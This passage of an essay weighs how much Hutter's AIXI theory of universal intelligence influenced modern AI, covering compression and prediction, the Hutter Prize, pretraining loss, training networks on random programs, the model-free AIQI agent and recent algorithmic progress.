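The earlier work also contributed a technique for exploration. DQN scored nothing in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points. In 2016 Marc Bellemare and colleagues at DeepMind used a method derived from context-tree weighting to estimate how unfamiliar each screen was, and gave the agent extra reward for reaching unfamiliar ones. The agent then explored much more of the game. Their predictor came from the approximation of AIXI, but AIXI itself has no novelty bonus.

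### Prediction as compression

There is a stronger case that the theory anticipated language models, because of the link between prediction and compression. If a sender and a receiver run the same predictor on a text, the sender can use fewer bits for symbols that the predictor rates as more likely. A symbol with a predicted probability of *p* takes about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits, so a symbol with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. The length of the compressed text is therefore about equal to the predictor's total log loss in bits, so better prediction produces a smaller file.

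In 2006, Hutter used this link to launch a contest with prizes for compressing text from Wikipedia. He argued that compressing well is closely related to predicting well and ultimately to acting intelligently. He wrote that the best possible compressor of an encyclopaedia should "understand" all human knowledge. The contest was a way of reducing "the slippery concept of intelligence to hard file size numbers".

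Developers now create large language models by training a network to predict text, a stage called pretraining, in which they minimise log loss. They have also begun to use this loss as a public measure of progress. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss of his company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed that AI companies base shared safety limits on it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculates that the logarithmic measure he used had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his company's figures. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the loss as measuring how well a model compresses the information in text before any further training.

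The published losses resemble what Hutter's contest measures, but they leave out the size of the network, which can be much larger than the text. The contest counts the size of both the compressed file and the decompression program, just as Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program.

The figures also show that compression is only part of what makes these models capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns from reward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining.

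This result gives AIXI little support, because a defender could have explained either outcome. The defender can say that the theory implies this one, since AIXI combines a predictor with the pursuit of reward. If lower loss had accounted for all the progress, the defender could have said that this confirmed the importance of universal prediction. Hutter's contest is better evidence because he claimed in advance that compressing human text would require something like understanding.

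But the idea predates his theory. Claude Shannon connected prediction with compression in 1951, when he estimated the information content of English by asking people to guess the next letter of a text.

### Training a network towards universal prediction

Genewein and colleagues argue more precisely for a connection between language models and Solomonoff induction. Their argument relies on the fact that a model trained on many different sources can learn to make Bayesian predictions without anyone programming Bayes's rule into it.

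Legg's example of the three coins shows how this works. Suppose we train a network on a huge number of short sequences. For each sequence, we choose at random a fair, double-headed or double-tailed coin and toss it five times. The sequences aren't labelled with the coin that produced them. After four heads, the prediction with the lowest average loss is a probability of 33/34 for another head, which is the Bayesian answer. A network that minimises its loss must therefore give that answer. After training, it can do this for a new sequence without any change to its internal settings, because training has in effect done the Bayesian calculation in advance.

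If random programs for a universal machine replace the coins, the prediction with the lowest average loss is Solomonoff's, because short programs come up more often, as under the universal prior. In 2024 Jordi Grau-Moya and colleagues, including Hutter and Veness, trained several kinds of network, including transformers, the type used in language models, on the output of such programs. Larger networks predicted this data better, and what they had learned partly carried over to other kinds of sequence.

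Genewein and colleagues write that this recipe could "in principle" reach the universal limit. No actual network can reach it, because every network is computable and Solomonoff's predictor is not. The training data also have to come from programs that produce their output within a reasonable time. The definition still guided this research, since without a theory there would be no reason to train a network on the output of random programs.

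Language models learn from human text. Genewein and colleagues argue that predicting a vast and varied collection of text also approximates universal compression, and that the approximation improves with scale. Their argument assumes a network that can express good enough predictors and a training method that can find them. Developing such a network and training method is most of the difficulty of building AI. Human text also differs greatly from the output of random programs, so a network trained on it learns what people tend to write about, which may be why the network is useful.

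Following AIXI, one would turn the predictor into an agent by adding explicit planning. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far the software that lets today's models act as agents adds such planning, or whether models trained with reward learn to plan implicitly. They also write that current models are weak in practice at continual learning and robust planning, among other things. AIXI does both by definition, but its formula does not show how to make a network do them.

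### A universal agent without a model of the world

Most practical reinforcement learning, including DQN, uses model-free methods, in which the agent learns how good its actions are without predicting what it will observe. But for many years, every agent that researchers had proved optimal in Hutter's general setting used a model of its environment, as AIXI does. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Yegon Kim and Juho Lee describe the first exception, AIQI.

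AIQI applies Bayesian updating to rules for predicting its own future reward. Given the history and a possible action, each rule assigns probabilities to the total reward over the next *H* cycles, with later rewards discounted. AIQI averages the rules' predictions and usually takes the action with the highest expected total, but acts at random with a small, fixed probability. It never simulates the environment or looks ahead.

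The main difficulty is that the agent learns the true total only after a delay. If *H* is 3, the total for an action in cycle 10 includes the rewards of cycles 10, 11 and 12, so the agent cannot yet use it in cycle 11. Kim and Lee solve this by rotating through several predictors. Each predicts only once every *N* cycles, where *N* is at least *H*, so the true total for its last prediction is always available before it predicts again.

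With suitable settings, AIQI provably ends up performing within any chosen margin of the best possible policy. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that the predictors must include the true rule for the rewards that AIQI's own behaviour brings. A reflective oracle can meet this requirement. AIXI has no such guarantee for small margins, because it is deterministic and may stop exploring too soon. AIQI never stops exploring, so it keeps taking random actions even where they might be dangerous. Unlike some Bayesian agents, it may also fail to learn the best behaviour from another agent's history.

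This result makes the theory fit current practice better, but it came 37 years after Q-learning. It also doesn't explain why DQN worked, because DQN trains one neural network of limited size, while the proof is about a mixture of every rule that a program with the oracle can express.

### Whether the definition guided anyone

Without the theory, the approximation of AIXI and the networks trained on random programs would probably not exist, and Hutter would have had less reason to start his contest. But none of these became the basis of today's leading systems, which are built on methods with other origins, such as neural networks, Q-learning and training on log loss. This supports the judgement of Genewein and colleagues that the theory was not the main driver of modern AI. Their judgement is especially credible because Hutter and Legg helped to write it.

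The theory may have had more influence on what people aimed for. Legg wrote his thesis on AIXI and universal intelligence before he co-founded DeepMind to build general AI. The company's early work on learning many games with one algorithm fits his definition of intelligence as success in a wide range of environments. It is hard to tell how much difference the mathematics made, because someone could pursue general AI with only the informal definition, and the co-founders may have had that ambition anyway.

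Hutter predicted in 2012 that his theory would speed up progress towards general AI by giving the field rigorous foundations, but there is little sign that it has. His analogy with chess suggests the same expectation, because programmers built strong chess programs by simplifying minimax. He could reply that his claim to have reduced AI to a computational problem was never about how people would build AI systems. A definition can be correct even if nobody uses it, and engineers can solve a computational problem without knowing its exact statement.

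### What recent algorithmic progress implies

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, although he still considers computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If he is right, the main task after 2000 was to find better methods, and running the existing ones on faster computers would not have been enough. Genewein and colleagues similarly argue that giving brute-force search more computing power fails in almost every realistic domain, and that progress comes from searching more efficiently, for example with better prior assumptions or learned estimates of value.

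This is compatible with Hutter's claim if inventing algorithms counts as computation, but most of the work was inventing methods that the definition does not contain.

Kaplan's statement does not show that these inventions required a new idea of what intelligence is, because "algorithmic progress" is a broad category. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as needing less computing power to reach the same capability, which includes filtering the training data better. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better models and training methods. They trained small models using published methods and data sets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better models and training methods reduced it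 by a factor of 3.7. Their experiments covered only pretraining and were far smaller than the training of a leading model.

If the same is true of larger models, much of the apparent progress in computing is progress in choosing training data. AIXI's formula doesn't include that choice, because AIXI starts from the universal prior and learns from whatever the environment returns. For a real system, somebody has to decide which data are worth including, and that decision acts partly as a prior.

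Algorithms and computing power are also hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations that help little in small training runs help much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, a new network design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale but 4 times as efficient with 100,000 times as much computing power. Researchers who could test such a design only on small computers might reject it, so the growth of computing power may have made some of the algorithmic progress possible.

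The distinction between inventing and computing may also become less clear. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI systems contributing to them. If AI systems eventually invent most new algorithms, calling the remaining problem computational will be more accurate than it was in 2000, because computers will be doing the inventing. But people would have reached that point mostly with methods not derived from Hutter's definition.
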